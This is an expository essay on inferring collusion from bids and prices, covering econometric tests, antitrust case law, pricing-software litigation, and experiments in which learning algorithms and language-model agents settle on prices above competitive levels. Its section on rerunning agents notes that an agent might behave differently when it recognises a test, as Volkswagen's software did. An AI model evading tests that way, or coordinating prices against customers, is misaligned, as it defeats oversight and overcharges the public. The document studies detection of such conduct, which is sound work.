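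The log marginal likelihoods for competition and for collusion between firms 2 and 4 differ by 349, giving a likelihood ratio of about 10¹⁵¹ in favour of competition. No realistic prior odds could outweigh this. Bajari and Ye nevertheless do not regard the result as definitive proof, and there are good reasons to doubt a number of this size. Spread over 450 bids, the ratio is a factor of only about 2.2 per bid. The calculation multiplies these factors as if each bid were separate evidence, but a mistaken assumption about markups would affect all of them. The marginal likelihoods also describe the costs implied by each model, which differ between models, whereas a standard Bayesian analysis would compare the probability of the same observed bids under each model.

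The result depends mostly on the expert prior, and both experts ran firms among the eleven largest in the market under investigation. Such bidders know the costs well, but any who colluded would have a motive to report low markups. The competitive model also conflicts with the experts' beliefs, since it implies that 10% of markups exceed 24%, while the experts thought that only 1% exceed 15%. The comparison still favors it because the collusive models conflict with those beliefs more.

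The posterior probability of 1.00 is relative to the three models compared, which do not include a cartel of firms 2, 4 and 5 or a cartel of all the firms. The correlation between firms 2 and 4 does not directly affect this probability, because the likelihood depends on the level of costs and treats the firms' remaining cost differences as independent.

### Shared costs that the analyst does not see

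Honest firms will fail the test of conditional independence if they share a cost that is missing from the regression. Bajari and Ye give the example of three bidders, two of whom always use a quote from the same subcontractor. When the quote is high, those two bid high and the third does not.

The study's first regression had a similar problem because it left out past work in the state, and many pairs of firms failed both tests. Contractors who heard about the pattern immediately suggested that familiarity with state regulations mattered, and adding a measure of it removed many of the failures. The contractors could not think of a missing cost that would explain the results for firms 2 and 4 or firms 2 and 5, but that is weak evidence that no such cost exists.

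The assumption of independent private costs can also be wrong. If a road is in worse condition than the plans suggest, the work will cost more for whoever wins, and each bidder may have partial and overlapping information about this. Somaini estimated a model of highway bidding in Michigan that allows for common costs and for private information that is not independent. In such a market, bids can be correlated even under full competition.

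### Cartels that pass the tests

A cartel of all the bidders can pass both tests easily. Bajari and Ye describe one in which each firm calculates its competitive bid and submits 1.1 times that amount. The bids remain independent and exchangeable, but the public pays 10% more. Bajari and Ye knew of no real cartel that had deliberately submitted phantom bids good enough to pass both tests.

Imhof (2017), in *Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels*, applied the tests to a proven cartel. From 1999 to 2005, every road-building firm in the Swiss canton of Ticino joined weekly meetings and rigged every contract. A perfect test would have flagged all 133 pairs of bidders examined. At the 5% level, the tests rejected conditional independence for only 11% of the pairs and exchangeability for 32%, and about 40% failed at least one of the two tests.

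After the cartel collapsed, 15% of pairs failed the conditional independence test and 9% failed the exchangeability test. If the later years were competitive, these are false-positive rates. A failed exchangeability test then multiplies the odds of collusion by about 3.7, while a failed independence test slightly lowers them. Both estimates are rough because the later sample has only 47 pairs and covers a market still in transition.

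The cartel's rules help explain why its bids looked normal. It allocated contracts largely by free capacity and location, the same variables the regression uses for costs, and it required members to be able to justify every item in a phantom bid. Positive and negative correlations also cancelled out. Firms 9 and 15 in the Swiss data both bid on 62 contracts, and their errors had a correlation of only −0.06. The correlation was 0.35 on the 50 contracts that both lost and −0.89 on the 12 that one of them won.

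When Imhof used only contracts that one member of the pair had won, 69% of pairs failed. Part of this apparently large improvement in recall comes from the selection, because the winner's error tends to be low and the loser's higher in any auction, honest or not. The method would therefore need a trial on honest bidders selected in the same way.

Schurter (2023), in *Identification and Inference in First-Price Auctions with Collusion*, shows that even a partial cartel can defeat both tests at little cost. If each member bids as if it were competing against the firms outside the cartel, the tests flag colluders no more often than innocent firms. Schurter's remedy is to change the amount of competition for reasons unrelated to what bidders think the contract is worth, and see how each bidder responds.

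In one of his examples, the highest bid wins an auction and two of the three bidders collude. A colluder that values the object at 0.60 faces only one real rival, so it bids 0.30. An analyst who assumes that all three compete would infer a value of 0.50. When a fourth bidder enters, the colluder raises its bid to 0.40, and the analyst would infer a value of 0.56. The object has not changed, so the competitive assumption must be wrong for this bidder. The inferred value would stay the same for an honest bidder. But the change would prove nothing if the fourth bidder had entered because the object was unusually valuable.

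### Agents whose decisions can be rerun

The operator of AI agents can repeat each decision with a different set of rivals, which Bajari and Ye could not do with a 1996 auction. Suppose several agents bid for computing jobs on behalf of different owners. To test exchangeability, the operator can give rival B the costs and bidding record that rival A had, and rerun the agent against B. To apply Schurter's method, the operator can add a competitor at random. Neither experiment depends on choosing the right regression, and a complete log of what each agent received makes the operator less likely to overlook a common cause.

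The rerun has to include each agent's memory. If the agents reached an agreement earlier and the operator erases their memory of it, they may compete in the rerun and look innocent. Running the agents both with and without their memory would measure its effect. Chassang and Ortner note that access to a pricing program's code makes it possible in principle to test whether it tends to collude, but that software can behave differently when tested, as it did in Volkswagen's cars, where it kept emissions low during official tests but not on the road. An agent that recognises a rerun might also behave differently.

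The assumption of independent private costs fits AI agents poorly, because agents that run on the same model may misjudge a job in the same way. The formula that infers costs from bids is also doubtful for them, since it assumes that every bidder maximises expected profit and knows how its rivals tend to bid. Bajari and Ye argue that contractors who misjudge costs go out of business. A language model has not been through that selection and might bid high because of a phrase in its prompt, which the formula would wrongly treat as a markup.

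No one has decades of experience with the markups of AI agents, so an expert prior would be mostly a guess. For the competitive model, the investigator could instead base the prior on runs of each agent in isolation. The collusive model is harder to specify, because the investigator also needs to know how the agents would bid if they colluded. Instructing copies of the agents to collude would provide some data, but agents that start colluding on their own may bid differently.

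## Parallel prices before courts and competition authorities

Judges and competition authorities also have to infer agreements from prices, and they usually cannot rerun the firms' decisions. Their task is harder because some coordination is legal. US law forbids agreements to restrain trade, and EU law forbids agreements and "concerted practices". Firms that keep prices high by tacit coordination alone generally break neither rule.

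### Why matching prices are not enough

In *American Tobacco* (1946), the US Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy based on little more than matching prices. The three largest American tobacco companies had charged essentially identical prices from 1928 to 1940 and changed them in tandem, but nobody had evidence of an express agreement. The Court was more cautious in *Theatre Enterprises* (1954), where it held that "conscious parallelism", in which firms knowingly match each other, does not by itself prove a conspiracy.

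One reason for caution is that shared costs make prices match even under competition. Another is that a firm with few rivals knows they will follow any price cut, so it may not cut its price even if it has never spoken to them. Chassang and Ortner quote Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, who considered such pricing undesirable but saw no workable remedy, because a court would have to order each firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions when setting its price.

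### Matsushita, Twombly and Woodpulp II

In *Matsushita* (1986), American television makers accused Japanese electronics firms of conspiring to drive them out of business by selling below cost. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff relying solely on circumstantial evidence can reach trial only if that evidence "tends to exclude the possibility" that the firms acted independently. Conduct "as consistent with permissible competition as with illegal conspiracy" is not enough. The Court feared that mistaken verdicts would deter firms from offering low prices. Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues point out in *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law* (2011) that this concern is weaker when the alleged conspiracy raised prices.

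*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) applied similar reasoning to the complaint that opens a lawsuit. Regional telephone companies had stayed out of each other's territories, and the plaintiffs alleged that they had agreed to do so. The Court held that a complaint must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and that parallel conduct plus a bare assertion of conspiracy is not enough.

Plaintiffs normally get access to a firm's internal documents only after their complaint survives a motion to dismiss. Chassang and Ortner describe an older strategy in which plaintiffs used suspicious prices to open a case and then looked for direct evidence in the documents. A lawsuit against Nasdaq dealers began this way after two economists noticed that the dealers avoided quoting certain fractions of a dollar. *Twombly* made this strategy harder, but it also protects innocent firms from the cost of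 searching their files.

The EU's Court of Justice set a stricter rule in *Woodpulp II* (1993), holding that parallel conduct proves concertation only if concertation is the only plausible explanation. Concertation is the EU term for knowingly cooperating instead of competing. The European Commission had inferred it because wood-pulp producers announced similar prices at similar times. The Court's own experts attributed the pattern to a transparent market with a few large sellers, and the Court annulled most of the Commission's findings.

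### Plus factors

US courts call the additional evidence they look for "plus factors". Common ones include actions that would hurt a firm unless its rivals did the same, regular opportunities to communicate, and contrived explanations for contacts between rivals. Kovacic and colleagues object that courts rarely rank these factors or explain why some are stronger than others. They propose to rank them by strength, S, which is the likelihood ratio under another name. Bayes' rule then gives:

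P(collusion | factor) = 1 / (1 + O/S)

O is the odds against collusion given the parallel prices, before considering the factor. Kovacic and colleagues use odds of 3 to 1 against and compare two factors. The first is an instruction to sales staff to put "price before volume", a policy that leading members of the vitamins cartel adopted at a meeting in Zurich in 1989. A competing firm that stopped chasing sales would lose customers, so the policy makes little sense unless rivals also follow it. If 15% of cartels do this and only 0.1% of groups of competing firms do, S is 150 and the probability of collusion rises from 25% to 98%. The second factor is stable market shares. If they occur in two thirds of cartels and a fifth of competitive markets, S is 3.3 and the probability rises only to 53%.

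All these percentages are illustrative, and the 98% depends heavily on the 0.1%. If 1% of competing groups adopted the policy, the probability would be 83%, and if 5% did, it would be 50%. Kovacic and colleagues acknowledge that the share of competing groups that adopt the policy can't be estimated from records of past cartels, because those records include only cartels that were caught and no competitive markets. How strongly a factor indicates collusion also varies by industry. Machines that make linerboard, the flat outer layer of cardboard, run continuously at one speed, so producers' shares of output hardly change even without collusion.

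Several weak factors can add up to strong evidence. Suppose the odds are 10 to 1 against collusion and a plaintiff has two factors, each four times as likely to appear with collusion as without it. Either factor alone raises the probability of collusion to 29%. If they are conditionally independent, both together raise it to 62%. A judge who assesses and dismisses each factor separately would miss this combined effect, and *The Probative Synergy of Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation* (2021) argues that US federal courts routinely make that mistake. The opposite mistake is to count the same fact twice. If the second factor always accompanies the first, for example because customers who never switch suppliers also keep market shares stable, the probability remains 29%.

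### Translating legal standards into odds

The legal standards have rough equivalents in these terms:

| Standard | What the evidence has to do | Rough translation |
|---|---|---|
| *Twombly*, for a complaint | Make an agreement plausible | Likelihood ratio above 1, with no fixed posterior |
| *Matsushita*, to reach a trial | Tend to exclude independent action | Likelihood ratio above 1, and perhaps high enough for even posterior odds |
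| US civil verdict | Make an agreement more likely than not | Posterior odds above 1 |
| US criminal verdict | Prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt | Posterior odds of about 10 |
| *Woodpulp II*, for parallel conduct alone | Leave no other plausible explanation | High likelihood ratio against each plausible innocent explanation |

The entry for *Matsushita* is uncertain. Kovacic and colleagues require only that the evidence raise the probability of collusion above its prior, and any likelihood ratio above 1 does that. But then a ratio of 1.1 would be enough for a trial even if the prior were 1%, and it's hard to imagine a judge accepting that. If a reasonable jury must be able to find an agreement more likely than not, a prior of 25% requires a ratio above 3. For complaints, the Supreme Court said in *Twombly* that plausibility is not a probability requirement, so any number assigned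 to that standard is a commentator's interpretation, not the Court's.

*Woodpulp II* differs from the US standards in how it treats competing explanations. It lets a single plausible innocent explanation of the evidence defeat the case. An ordinary likelihood ratio averages over the innocent explanations, weighting each by its prior probability, so one that fits the evidence well can have little effect on the ratio if it was unlikely to begin with.

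A likelihood ratio is most misleading when it compares the wrong hypotheses. Suppose a market has a 10% prior probability of an agreement, 30% of tacit coordination and 60% of ordinary competition. An economist observes a price pattern with probability 0.6 under an agreement, 0.5 under tacit coordination and 0.01 under competition. The likelihood ratio of agreement to competition is 60, but the posterior probability of an agreement is only 28%, compared with 69% for tacit coordination and 3% for competition. The firms are almost certainly coordinating, but they probably have not broken the law.

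A null model for use in court therefore has to include lawful tacit coordination as well as ordinary competition, but the line between tacit coordination and agreement is unclear. Page complains in *Communication and Concerted Action* that US courts have been notably vague about what concerted action is. Calculation can't remove that vagueness, because P(evidence | agreement) has no definite value until someone defines "agreement".

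The threshold for a verdict also depends on the harm done by each kind of error. Kovacic and colleagues show that finding a firm liable minimises expected harm when

S > O × (harm of a wrongful conviction / harm of a wrongful acquittal)

If the initial odds are 3 to 1 against collusion, and a wrongful conviction is as harmful as a missed case of collusion, the evidence is sufficient when it is more than 3 times as likely under collusion as without it. If a wrongful conviction is nine times as harmful, as a 90% threshold implies, the evidence must be more than 27 times as likely under collusion. Arguably, a public agency that only wants to stop a practice should need less evidence than private plaintiffs, who can collect three times their losses.

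### Shared pricing software

Pricing software is a new common cause of parallel prices among competing firms. If ten hotels buy price recommendations from one company, their prices may move together because the same program is responding to the same market conditions. The hotels may also have bought the program so that it would coordinate their prices. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke agreement, with the software company as the hub and its customers as the spokes.

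In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on algorithmic pricing. People who had rented rooms on the Las Vegas Strip had sued hotels that licensed the same pricing software, and the court affirmed the dismissal of their case. It held that when several competitors choose the same service provider and prices then rise, this does not require further antitrust scrutiny. According to Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing First Appellate Decision Settlement and New Legislation Part 2*, the plaintiffs had originally alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy but dropped this claim on appeal. The court therefore did not decide what evidence would prove an agreement among the hotels.

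US antitrust agencies had argued for a broader view of agreement, under which firms can violate the law by accepting an invitation to act together, for instance by signing up with a common software provider (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing*, 2025). This resembles *Interstate Circuit* (1939), in which a cinema manager sent film distributors a letter that named all of them as addressees and demanded restrictions on rival cinemas. The distributors complied, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy without requiring proof that they had agreed among themselves. The analogy is closest when a software company tells each customer that its competitors are joining and that prices will rise as a result, whereas a hotel that simply buys a good forecasting tool has accepted no such invitation.

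The lawsuits over RealPage, a company that recommends rents to landlords, involve more specific allegations. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, quotes a tenants' complaint alleging that landlords agreed to set rents through RealPage and to stagger lease renewals to avoid a glut of empty apartments. Harrington cites mixed economic evidence. Calder-Wang and Kim found that rents rose more in booms and fell more in busts in buildings with pricing software than in other buildings, as they would if the software were a useful forecasting tool. They also found that wider use of the software could raise rents in all buildings, including those without it.

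The US Justice Department accused RealPage and landlords of unlawfully agreeing to share information. This theory relies less on inference from prices, since the department can use contracts and data feeds to show directly what the landlords shared. RealPage and the department settled in November 2025. The settlement does not establish that the landlords agreed on rents, but Secretariat's *Algorithmic Pricing, Antitrust Risk, and the Role of Economic Analysis* treats it as guidance on federal enforcement.

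Shared software may also weaken one of the strongest plus factors, a firm letting a rival learn its recent transactions. Kovacic and colleagues wrote in 2011 that a firm has no legitimate reason to do this. A landlord who sends such data to a software company can now say that it was paying for better forecasts, so the data transfer alone is less suspicious than before. How strongly the transfer suggests collusion depends on what the company does with the data and what the landlords knew about that use.

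California's AB 325, enacted in October 2025, forbids anyone to use or distribute a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. Legislators dropped an earlier proposal to ban algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data, as Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) notes. Under the new statute, plaintiffs suing under California's antitrust law must allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible but, as the California Legislature's analysis of the bill explains, no longer need to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. Daily Journal's *AB 325 and SB 763* points out that this applies to all collusion claims under that law, whether or not they involve an algorithm. Plaintiffs in California should therefore find it easier to get internal documents, but they still have to prove an agreement at trial. Federal claims remain subject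 to *Twombly*.

Some critics would lower the burden of proof further. The Capitol Forum's *New Technologies, Old Assumptions* argues that pricing algorithms make collusion easier to sustain, so courts should worry less about false positives and more about missed cartels. If collusion has become more common, a given price pattern is more likely to come from it. But shared software also makes innocent prices move together more often, which lowers the pattern's likelihood ratio.

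### Harrington's adoption test

Harrington's 2024 paper proposes a way to tell whether competitors agreed to adopt a third party's algorithm or each chose it alone. Adopting the algorithm is not suspicious in itself, because a firm can profit from software that tracks demand whatever its rivals do. Harrington instead examines how the software company would design the algorithm in each case, given that it wants to maximise what customers will pay.

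In his model, each firm sells a − b × (own price) + d × (rivals' average price), where a is the current strength of demand. A firm with the software charges more when demand is strong and less when it is weak, while a firm without the software cannot see how strong demand is and charges one price throughout.

Suppose first that each firm decides alone whether to buy the software. The most a firm will pay is the profit it would make with the software minus the profit it would make without it while its rivals still use it. If the software company raised the firms' average price, both profits would increase, but the profit without the software would increase more, because a firm without it could undercut the rest. Firms would then pay less for the software. The company therefore does best by leaving the average price at the competitive level and selling only the ability to adjust prices as demand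 changes.

Under an agreement, either all the firms adopt the pricing software or none does. If they don't adopt it, nobody in the market has it, so their profit does not depend on the algorithm's design. The software company therefore does best by maximising the adopters' joint profit, as a cartel manager would. It sets higher prices when more firms join, since fewer outsiders remain to undercut them.

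Harrington illustrates his formulas with b = 1, d = 0.75, a cost of 10 per unit and an average a of 100. They then give these average prices:

| Share of firms that adopt | All firms, independent adoption | Adopters, with an agreement | Non-adopters, with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 88 | 97 | 89 |
| 50% | 88 | 113 | 94 |
| 75% | 88 | 142 | 105 |

The table suggests three signs of an agreement: adopters' prices rise with the adoption rate, non-adopters' prices do too, and adopters charge more on average than non-adopters. Harrington recommends testing for the first, because non-adopters may take time to respond to their rivals' higher prices, and adopters with lower costs may charge less than non-adopters even under an agreement. To run this test, an economist would regress adopters' prices on the adoption rate, using changes over time or differences between local markets.

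In the model, prices respond equally strongly to demand with and without an agreement, so a sharp rise during a busy week does not distinguish the two cases. A rush to adopt the software does not distinguish them either, because even when firms adopt independently, the software is worth about 86% more to each firm when three quarters of firms use it than when one quarter do, given the values above.

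Harrington supports his test by citing a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. They inferred from public price data when stations had adopted pricing software, and found that adopters charged more when more stations had adopted it. But prices could also rise without an agreement if the programs learned to coordinate tacitly. Harrington's model leaves out this possibility because its algorithm responds only to demand, not to rivals' past prices. His test can therefore reject the hypothesis that firms adopted the software independently and priced competitively, but it can't show that they agreed on anything.

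### Errors in the adoption test

Firms that adopt the software early may differ from those that adopt it late. If high-cost firms adopt first, adopters' average cost falls as others join, which can hide the effect of an agreement. If low-cost firms adopt first, firms with no agreement can appear to have one. Harrington replies that adoption may vary for reasons unrelated to prices, such as the difficulty of installing the software or a shortage of sales staff at the vendor. An investigator would have to show that this was true in the market under investigation.

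Data from periods of unusual demand can also mislead. Suppose firms adopt independently, but the economist has data only from periods when the demand parameter a was 110 instead of its average of 100. The software follows demand more closely when more firms use it, so the adopters' price would rise from about 94 at 25% adoption to 99 at 75%, even without an agreement. Harrington recommends using data that cover the full range of conditions for which the company designed its algorithm.

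A software company that knew about the test could flatten the relation between prices and adoption. Harrington answers that this would reduce its customers' profits and therefore its own fees, so it probably would not do so completely. ThinkSet, a consultancy's magazine, raises the separate problem that firms may override the recommended prices.

Even a correct positive result may not show who knew about the scheme. If only some adopters have an agreement, the test does not show which ones. In *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, Harrington also warns that a software company may have an incentive to recommend prices above the competitive level without its customers' support or knowledge, which limits what high prices can prove about the customers.

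Harrington uses *Eturas*, a 2016 European case, to connect prices with knowledge. In that case, an online booking system told travel agencies that it had capped their discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that a court may presume that agencies aware of the message took part in collusion, unless they distanced themselves publicly, reported the cap to the authorities or otherwise rebutted the presumption. Harrington argues that customers who pay for a pricing algorithm are more culpable than those agencies, provided they knew that it was available to all their competitors and designed to reduce competition. His test cannot establish that knowledge, so he treats it as one plus factor among other evidence. He does not estimate how often the test would flag innocent markets, so its strength as a plus factor, as Kovacic and colleagues define it, is unknown. He discloses that a defendant in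 litigation over hotel software hired him after he had begun the study, though nobody funded the paper.

An investigator with access to the algorithm can run an experiment that needs no market data. The investigator enters many levels of demand, records the prices, and repeats this for different adoption rates. If firms adopt the algorithm independently, a higher adoption rate raises prices when demand is above average and lowers them when it is below, whereas if they have an agreement, a higher rate raises prices at nearly all levels of demand. At a demand of 80, for example, moving from 25% to 75% adoption would lower the price from 76 to 65 under independent adoption and raise it from 85 to 119 under an agreement. The experiment works only if the adoption rate is an input to the algorithm or the company has kept old versions.

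The reasoning behind the test fits a specialised pricing service better than a general-purpose language model. A company that sells a model for writing, programming and many other tasks has little reason to design it around the profits of competing hotels. If agents running on such a model set the hotels' prices, and those prices rise as more hotels use it, the cause might be a tendency in the model's output.

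### Statistical screens

Even before they have a case that would succeed in court, authorities can use statistical tests called screens to search many markets for suspicious patterns and choose which to investigate. Harrington's regression could serve as a screen where adoption dates and prices are available. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) reports that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority is screening for algorithmic collusion and using AI to help detect rigged bids for public contracts. The authority uses such tools to supplement legal and economic analysis.

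Chassang and Ortner favour "safe tests", which competitive firms pass with a probability that approaches 1 as data accumulate. The criterion is whether any plausible competitive model could explain the firms' behaviour. In a procurement auction, for instance, an economist can estimate how a slightly different bid would have changed a firm's chance of winning, then check whether any plausible cost would make its actual bids profitable choices. Chassang and Ortner suggest that failing such a test might persuade a judge to let a case proceed under *Twombly*. They cite work showing that safe tests do not create new opportunities for collusion when firms adapt to them.

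The protection for innocent firms depends on the definition of competition. In the basic version, a firm competes if it maximises its current profit given what its rivals do. A firm that sells cheaply now to gain experience and cut its future costs would fail the test, although it may be competing hard. Firms that coordinate tacitly can fail too. A failed safe test is therefore evidence against ordinary competition, but a court would still need evidence of an agreement.

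A screen can also help produce direct evidence. Under leniency programmes, the first cartel member to confess can avoid punishment, so a firm that expects an investigation has a reason to confess before its partners do. The CMA now offers leniency to firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and it offers informants rewards of up to £250,000. Direct evidence can make an algorithmic case simple. In a 2016 case, the CMA found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to carry out the agreement.

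If there is no such evidence, the CMA may still be able to use a market investigation, which lets it remedy competition problems caused by coordination without establishing whether the firms reached an understanding.

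## Pricing algorithms that settle on high prices

Researchers can simulate a whole market of pricing programs, fix every seller's costs, remove any way to send messages, and rerun a round with one thing changed. Prices in these markets often settle well above the competitive level and move together. The design rules out an explicit agreement and a shared rise in costs as explanations, which leaves tacit coordination and independent action, such as two programs that each make a mistake in learning.

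### The forced price cut

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2020. Their simulated sellers used Q-learning, in which a program keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and adjusts its estimates based on the profits it receives. The sellers had access to recent prices, so they could learn to respond differently to different prices. They learned to charge more than the competitive price without being programmed to coordinate.

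Banchio and Mantegazza point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* that Calvano and colleagues also examined the sellers' strategies, because high prices alone could have been a mistake by badly designed algorithms. Once prices had settled, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price. Its rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The researchers concluded that the sellers had learned to punish price cuts and then resume cooperation, the kind of scheme Harrington treats as the core of collusion.

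Later experiments with language models use the same market, so its incentives are worth working out. Each unit costs a seller 1 to make, and seller 1's share of demand is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

The competitive price is 1.47, at which neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone. The two sellers together would earn most at 1.92. The formula then gives these profits per round:

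| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Seller 1 cuts to 1.66, seller 2 stays at 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

The cut earns seller 1 an extra 0.07 for one round. If it triggers even one round at the competitive price, seller 1 loses 0.11 in that round, so a reasonably patient seller has no reason to cut.

The rival's price cut may be an attempt to win back customers rather than a punishment. If the rival cares only about the next round and expects the other seller to stay at 1.66, it earns the most by charging about 1.55. A cut well below 1.55 would be better evidence of punishment. The return to the high price also suggests that the sellers are not simply maximizing their next-round profits, because two sellers doing so would drift down to 1.47 and stay there.

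Epivent and Lambin have questioned whether even the full pattern, in which prices fall after a forced cut and then return, reflects a strategy of punishment. The forced cut may instead take the programs to a combination of prices that they have rarely encountered since their early experiments. Their estimates there are poor, so they may charge almost anything until they happen to get back to familiar prices. A useful control is to force one seller to raise its price. A rise takes no customers from the rival, so the rival has nothing to punish. If the rival still cuts its price and both prices then recover, the programs are probably reacting to unfamiliar prices in general.

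Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, cite two more reasons for doubt. Den Boer and colleagues examined the algorithm in detail and concluded that the simulations are not enough evidence that it systematically learns collusive strategies. Abada and Lambin showed that too little experimentation can produce outcomes that look collusive.

### Learners that fall into step

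Banchio and Mantegazza show how programs can keep prices high without a punishment strategy. Suppose two sellers can each charge a high or a low price. Each earns 0.6 if both charge the high price and 0.3 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 1 and the other earns nothing. The low price therefore earns more whatever the rival does. Each seller is a simple Q-learner that observes only its own profits, so it cannot learn a rule such as "match the rival's last price".

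While both sellers charge the high price, each one's estimate for that price stays near 0.6. Occasionally a seller tries the low price at random, earns 1 and raises its estimate for the low price. Eventually one seller switches to the low price. The other then earns nothing and soon switches as well. Both now earn 0.3, so their estimates for the low price fall. Neither tries the high price often enough to learn that it earns nothing against a low-priced rival, so their old estimates for the high price remain too favourable. Both sellers then return to the high price at nearly the same time, and the cycle starts again.

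The sellers experiment independently, but their errors become correlated because each one's profit depends on what the other does. Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling". The sellers end up charging the high price most of the time. The effect disappears if a program updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, for example because it learns after each round what the other price would have earned. An investigator who controls the programs could make this change. If prices then fell to the competitive level, the high prices probably came from outdated estimates.

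This complicates the test of conditional independence. The two sellers' prices can be correlated even after an analyst accounts for all outside inputs, because the prices affect each other through the sellers' profits. This correlation requires neither a common cause in the usual sense nor a shared understanding between the sellers.

*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies even simpler sellers, called bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among options and track the average reward from each. They have no information about a rival, including whether one exists. Douglas and colleagues call it "naive collusion" when two such sellers settle on the high price.

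Whether this happens depends on how often the sellers choose the same price in the same round. Using the profits above, suppose that whichever price a seller charges, its rival charges the same price in a share s of those rounds. The high price then earns 0.6s on average, and the low price earns 0.3s + (1 − s), so the high price looks better once s exceeds about 0.77. If the rival chose at random between the two prices, s would be 0.5, and the low price would look better because it would earn 0.65 on average, compared with 0.30 for the high price.

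Two copies of a deterministic bandit algorithm that start with the same estimates make the same choice and receive the same profit in every round. Each observes only the results of both sellers charging the same price, so it learns that the high price is better. Douglas and colleagues prove that such a pair always ends up at the high price. Algorithms that keep experimenting at a constant rate never settle there in the long run, while algorithms whose experiments gradually die out sometimes do, depending on chance events early on. A little randomness in how a deterministic algorithm breaks ties may not prevent the pair from settling on the high price.

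The deterministic sellers act alike because they run the same program, much as separate answers from a language model agreed because they shared a random seed. The match arises innocently, but it leads both sellers to learn to charge customers more. Douglas and colleagues note that many of the plus factors courts look for are absent here, including actions against a seller's own interest and attempts to communicate. They conclude that forbidding algorithms to use competitors' prices may not prevent high prices.

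Forcing one seller to cut its price can mislead an investigator in this setting too, because a rival that cannot see the cut may still try the low price after its own profit falls to zero. To test whether a seller that does receive price data is reacting to the price or to its lost profit, an experimenter could report a false price cut to it while leaving its profit unchanged. The seller would then react only if it responds to the price itself.

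### Language models as sellers

A language model can start setting prices after reading a page of instructions, without the long training in the market that Q-learners often need before they settle. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), used GPT-4 to set each seller's prices in the market described above. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, describes the design in detail and repeats the experiment with a cheaper model.

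In each of 300 rounds, the model received its costs, the last 100 rounds of market history and the notes it had written in the previous round, but not the demand formula. It then reasoned in writing, updated its notes and set a price. Fish and colleagues used two versions of the instructions, both of which told the model to maximise long-run profit. One also warned it not to undermine profitability, while the other encouraged it to explore and mentioned that charging less than a competitor can increase sales. They ran each version 21 times and compared prices over the last 50 rounds.

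Prices exceeded the competitive level under both versions. The warning about profitability led to clearly higher prices, in some runs above the price that maximises joint profit. Neither version mentioned coordination or retaliation.

To find out how the sellers sustained these prices, Fish and colleagues fitted the regression

price = constant + γ × own last price + δ × rival's last price + error

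Both γ and δ were positive. A seller charged more after its rival had raised its price and less after its rival had cut it, and these responses faded gradually. This fits a scheme of reward and punishment, but a positive δ is weak evidence for one, because in this market a seller that maximizes only its next-round profit should also charge more when its rival does. Its best price rises from 1.47 to 1.66 as the rival's rises from 1.47 to 1.92, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.4 without any coordination. However, such a seller would not keep its price near 1.92.

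Fish and colleagues found stronger evidence about the sellers' reasoning through an intervention. They returned finished runs to an earlier round, replaced a seller's notes with text expressing concern about a price war, and had it choose a price again. The seller then chose significantly higher prices. Concern about a price war can therefore cause high prices in these models, although the experiment does not show that the rival would have started one.

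Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the warning about profitability, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the price that maximises joint profit. With the other instructions, 29% ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below it. The two sellers' average prices were close in most runs, including runs near the competitive level. Similar prices are therefore weak evidence of whether customers are overpaying, and an investigator has to measure the price level separately.

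Language models can also keep prices high by producing too little. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, had models choose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs, while the market price followed from total output. Against a program that always made the best response to recent market results, the models' choices were close to competitive. Against each other, they produced less, and prices sometimes reached twice the competitive level. (The paper's abstract puts the maximum at 200% above that level, which would be three times.)

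Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the models were not just bad at the task, since they did well against the other program and invested close to the best amount. That makes incompetence less likely, but a model that mainly imitated its rival would also produce a competitive amount alongside a competitive rival, and could stay at a low output alongside another imitator.

### Mixed algorithms and additional sellers

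Most of these experiments match identical sellers, which should be the easiest case for coordination. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, made the sellers differ, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They first checked that the agents could find the best price for a monopolist and the competitive price for a single round, which they did to within 5%. They then told some agents to care about long-run profit ("patient" agents) and others to care only about the present. The revised version of January 2026 reports these results:

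| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two agents that care only about the present | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that cares only about the present | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learner that is still learning | 8% |
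| Two patient agents of different size (32 and 14 billion parameters) | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

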